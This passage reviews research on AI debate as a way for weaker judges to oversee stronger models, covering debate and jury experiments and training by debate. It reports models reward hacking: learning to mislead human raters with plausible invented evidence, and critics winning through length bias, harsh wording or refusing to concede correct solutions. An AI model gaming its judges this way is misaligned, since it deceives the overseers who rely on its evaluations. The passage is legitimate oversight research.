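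To imitate judges with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a false view of the subject and others to hold the true one. Debate significantly improved the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%) and GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%), but not of the other three models. The researchers also told the models to change their view if the debate gave them good reasons, so these scores may partly measure how a model balances two conflicting instructions.

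### Juries

Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several judges might reduce belief bias. Carro and colleagues tested this by grouping the human judges from their experiments and counting each group's votes. Simple majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident judges had more weight, the votes were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest figure for people in the study.

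Part of this improvement over the 57.6% for single judges arose because the juries included people from the group-discussion experiment, who did better individually. A fairer comparison is the 61.3% that all these judges averaged individually. Simple voting improved on that by about one point and weighted voting by four. If three judges were each right 61.3% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 67% of the time.

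Letting people discuss the debate didn't improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Discussion helps far more with the Wason card puzzle, where someone who has found the answer can show the others why it is right. Someone who correctly believes that supersonic airliners existed can't prove it to a group without access to outside sources.

AI judges on panels often followed the majority, whether or not it was right. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25.1% of the time, while judges in the majority did so 8.2% of the time. When the researchers required the panel to agree, these rates were 53.8% and 5.1%, and discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

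Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models did better, improving from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion. As with AI reviewers of scientific papers, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a fourth or fifth copy adds little. Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in these mixed panels different demographic profiles, so they can't separate the benefit of the profiles from that of using different models.

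### When a second speaker helps

The mixed results raise the question of what a debate needs to work. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose solutions a computer can check. One model proposed a solution and defended it. A copy of that model acted as a critic and was free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic, and the proposer still defended its own solution rather than an assigned one.

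Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct solutions and for recognising incorrect ones. The table shows how much higher the score was with a critic.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
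| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero. In all five pairs, the debaters were better than the judge at solving the problems, so that advantage alone wasn't enough. Only in the successful pairs was the critic also clearly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. A critic that can't do this better than the judge has no useful information to add, however well it argues.

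The judge also had to check what the critic said. In the successful pairs, judges tested the critic's objections, for example by working through an input on which the critic said the program would fail. In the other two pairs, judges tended to report only that the critic disagreed, and they checked the solution much less often than they did without a critic.

Where debate worked, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct ones they rejected hardly changed. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. It also isn't clear whether the rule applies to questions without a checkable answer, although Carro and colleagues consider their results for Claude Sonnet 4 consistent with it.

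Removing the rebuttals, which are supposed to narrow a dispute to one checkable point, made no measurable difference. A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit. The code and puzzles may have been simple enough for one objection to settle the dispute. Extra rounds may be more useful when developers train models on the judge's verdicts, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) suggests that they help most when the judge is weak.

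## Training models by debate

Most debate experiments end with the judge's verdict, but the original proposal uses the verdicts to train the models. A model in training may face the same judge many thousands of times, so it can learn to answer better, but it can also learn which mistakes the judge makes.

### More approval without more correct answers

A model can win more approval from a judge by giving more correct answers or by making its wrong answers more convincing. The second is called reward hacking, which means learning to score well by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. Sycophancy is one example.

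Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and half of a model's answers are correct. The model's approval rate is then 65%. If it learns to argue so confidently that the judge approves 70% of its wrong answers, its approval rate rises to 80%, although half of its answers are still wrong. To reach the same approval rate by giving better answers, it would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to 80%. Training can reinforce either change, because the reward depends only on the judge's approval.

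### An early demonstration

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training misleads real people. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training a model on human approval. A preference model or another automatic stand-in for human judgement supplies the reward. Wen and colleagues trained two small models this way:

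1. One model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it twice, with different stand-ins. The first had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the second from users' votes on chatbot answers in general.
2. The other model wrote programs. Its stand-in approved any program that passed two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.
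3. People then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes each and could run the code.

| | Change in human approval (points) | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong work approved, before and after |
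|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general votes | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. People approved more of the models' work mainly because they accepted more wrong answers, and in the first row they did worse than a coin toss. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because the readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

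Before training, the story model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer. Afterwards, it argued more consistently, its invented evidence was more plausible, and its fallacies about cause and effect were subtler. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs could pass.

### Was the experiment realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the stand-in judges never received the stories, and that during training the model received only about the first tenth of an average one. GPT-4o estimated that in 86% to 88% of cases, this wasn't enough to work out the answer. The model could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it could raise its score only by sounding convincing. The code also cut short about a third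 of the programming problems.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the story training with the general stand-in, but they provided the full stories, used a newer model and let it write out its reasoning before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. The original result therefore also depended on the older model or the lack of written reasoning.

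Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argue that many companies cut texts short to save computing power, and that human supervisors don't have time to check long documents either.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the test with human judges, and they retrained the model in only one of the three settings. The human judges in the original experiment could read the stories, but they still approved far more wrong answers after the model's training. That experiment therefore shows that training can make wrong answers more convincing when the model has no good way to correct them. It is weak evidence of how often this happens when developers give their models enough information.

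### From helpful critics to trained debaters

One way to protect a judge is to provide a critic. OpenAI researchers trained models to criticise summaries in 2022 and code in 2024. According to Elasky and colleagues, the criticisms helped people find flaws, but the critics also reported problems that didn't exist. The 2022 study found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

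Debate training rewards a model for winning arguments in front of a judge. An attempt in 2023 didn't make judges significantly more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first clear improvement. Their debaters argued about questions with two possible answers and had to defend the wrong one half the time, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to choose better answers.

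### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is the version of RLHF in which an AI judge replaces human feedback. Each round of training went as follows:

1. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, acting as the solver, receives a competition-style mathematics problem. It reasons in private, then writes out a solution.
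2. The same model, acting as the critic, reads the solution and writes a short criticism.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. Training adjusts the model in both roles. The judge never changes.

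The critic is only there for training. When the model goes into use, developers would keep just the solver's first answer.

The researchers compared training by debate with two alternatives: training in which the judge saw only the solution, and training in which an automatic checker rewarded correct answers. In the two versions with a judge, they used the correct answers only to measure results. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that rate but soon exceeded it.

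### Measuring whether the judge still works

To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which depends on four counts:

- *a* is the number of correct answers the judge accepts.
- *b* is the number of wrong answers it accepts.
- *c* is the number of correct answers it rejects.
- *d* is the number of wrong answers it rejects.

MCC = (*a* × *d* − *b* × *c*) ÷ √((*a* + *b*) × (*a* + *c*) × (*d* + *b*) × (*d* + *c*))

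The result is 1 for a judge that is always right, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

Suppose 70 of a solver's 100 answers are correct. At first, the judge accepts 63 of the correct answers and 9 of the wrong ones. After some reward hacking, it accepts 68 of the correct answers and 24 of the wrong ones:

before: (63 × 21 − 9 × 7) ÷ √(72 × 70 × 30 × 28) ≈ 0.61

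after: (68 × 6 − 24 × 2) ÷ √(92 × 70 × 30 × 8) ≈ 0.29

The solver's approval rate has risen from 72% to 92% without any more correct answers. The judge's accuracy has fallen from 84% to 74%, just four points above the 70% it would get by accepting every answer. The MCC has fallen by more than half, which reflects the damage more clearly.

### What debate gained

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
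|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Training on correct answers shows roughly how much the model could have learned with a judge that made no mistakes. The critic closed almost half of the gap:

share of the gap recovered = (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 45%

That percentage is imprecise because the 77.3% comes from a single training run. If another run had reached 76.3%, the percentage would be 57%, and at 78.3% it would be 37%. The gain is about two percentage points.

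After the peak, with the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the MCC held up for much longer. These later results matter more than the peak because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

The solver trained with only a judge learned to influence the judge instead of improving its mathematics. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions used one such tactic. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic as well didn't develop the same tactics, though it still skipped steps.

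Models also seem to learn reward hacking easily. Those trained on a judge's verdicts scored almost as well on new problems as on practice problems, while those trained on correct answers showed a much larger gap. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same across problems, whereas each kind of problem requires different mathematics.

Simpler remedies failed. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one. Making the solver write numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and its accuracy later fell more steeply.

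The researchers also told some solvers to give wrong answers. These solvers obeyed at first, but during training they learned to ignore the instruction and ended up about as accurate as the others. Apparently it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a deliberate mistake. This also happened without a critic, so the benefit isn't specific to debate.

### Critics that won by length

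Debate training worked only after the researchers limited what the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critic began writing much longer messages and won on almost every problem. The DeepMind team wrote in a blog post about the study that the solver's accuracy also collapsed.

The critic was exploiting length bias, a judge's tendency to favour longer texts whatever their quality. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues that found this bias in AI judges. Length bias also affects training on human approval. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained on votes from a question-and-answer website learned to write longer but worse answers. In the persuasion experiments, listeners also changed their views more when the AI could write at length.

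Kenton and colleagues limited critics to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised them for exceeding the limit. All three limits stabilised the training, although critics with 150 words became more aggressive and sometimes won too easily. However, a critic with a word limit may not have room to explain a subtle error in the solver's argument. In a long proof, it might have to restate two distant steps and show why they conflict, which is hard to do in 50 words. The judge might then miss the kind of mistake it most needs help to see.

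Word limits didn't make the critics honest, either. Most were told to confirm correct solutions, and early in training they often did. But critics received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not it was correct, so by the end they rarely conceded. Some of their objections identified real gaps, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

The DeepMind team compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. The team accepts that the critic may lie as long as the solver improves, because only the solver's answer matters in the end.

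In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. A critic rewarded only for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so fairly well. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in convincing the judge, whose verdicts may change too rarely or too unpredictably for the critic to learn from them.

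### Better answers, worse verdicts

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result from a similar set-up in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. Their solver and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The solver's accuracy rose during training and ended between that of a solver trained without a critic and that of one trained on correct answers. But in the version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to condemn every solution in strong language, which led the judge to reject more and more correct solutions.

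One likely reason the solver kept improving while the judge got worse is that training scored each solution against the average of eight attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution still tends to score above average, so training favours it.

Wells and colleagues blame two features of their design. The critic always gains when the judge rejects a solution, and it has the last word. But both features were also present in the main DeepMind experiment, where the judge held up much better, so they can't fully explain the difference. The experiments differed in other ways:

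| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Hard for the model at the start | Mostly within its ability at the start |
| Longest message from the critic | 50 to 150 words | Somewhat under 600 words |
| Critic's turns | One | One or two |

The length of the criticism is the most plausible explanation, because DeepMind's critics also dominated when they had no word limit. The judge's ability probably mattered too. A stronger judge in Wells and colleagues' experiment still began to reject correct solutions, but more slowly and less often. Each team varied some of these features within its own experiment, but the two experiments also used different models, problems and training methods, so the explanation remains a guess. Wells and colleagues ran each version only once and call their results an illustration.

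### How good do the critic and the judge have to be?

Training a critic is expensive, so it would help to know whether an untrained one is enough. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* studied this question without training any models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and 50 criticisms of each solution. The researchers then selected the solutions that a weaker judge preferred, to roughly imitate the effect of training.

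On programming problems, selecting solutions the judge rated highly lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but also selecting the most effective criticisms made no reliable difference. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues got no better results with critics that didn't learn during training than with no critic.

The two findings may be compatible. Selecting from 50 solutions can only find tactics that the model already uses, whereas training can develop new ones that an unchanging critic can't handle. Arcadia Alignment's sample was also too small to detect modest effects.

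Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models in their May 2026 study, but they found that critics mainly prevented judges from approving wrong solutions. They argue that this mistake does the most harm in training because it teaches the model to repeat wrong solutions, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. How much critics helped also depended on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for one pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

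Elasky and colleagues conclude in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an updated account that adds mathematics problems, that the judge has to be above a certain level of ability. Kenton and colleagues' results partly support this. When they prevented their judge from reasoning privately and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, the critic could easily mislead it with false claims. With this weaker judge, letting the solver reply to the critic brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. The extra reply made no difference with the normal judge.

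### Beyond mathematics

Kenton and colleagues could detect reward hacking because they had the correct answers. If a developer trains a model to write policy essays, approval may be the only measure available, and rising approval will look like progress. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against reasoning judges on tasks without checkable answers achieved high scores by learning to write text that misled the judges. The same text scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, and even a judge as strong as GPT-4.1 was vulnerable. The study didn't include a critic, so it doesn't show whether debate would have prevented this.

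Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when a question has no definite answer. Carro and colleagues found that debates about facts outside mathematics helped human judges but not most AI judges. This is also discouraging for training by debate, because human judges are too slow to supervise it on this scale.

Even in mathematics, exposing a flaw didn't show whether the final answer was correct, which is what the judge had to decide, because a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. A judge that accepted the critic's objection might therefore have to solve the problem itself. It can't do that in a dispute about rent control, for example. It could assess the quality of the argument instead, but length and confident wording are most likely to sway that kind of assessment.

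The DeepMind team suggests testing debate on such tasks by keeping a stronger judge out of the training and treating its verdicts as the correct answers. This would reveal when a model had learned to fool the weaker judge used in training, but it would miss any weakness that both judges shared. Some disputes depend on values, such as how to weigh tenants' security against owners' rights. A critic could still expose false claims and bad inferences, but there would be no correct verdict to measure the judge against.
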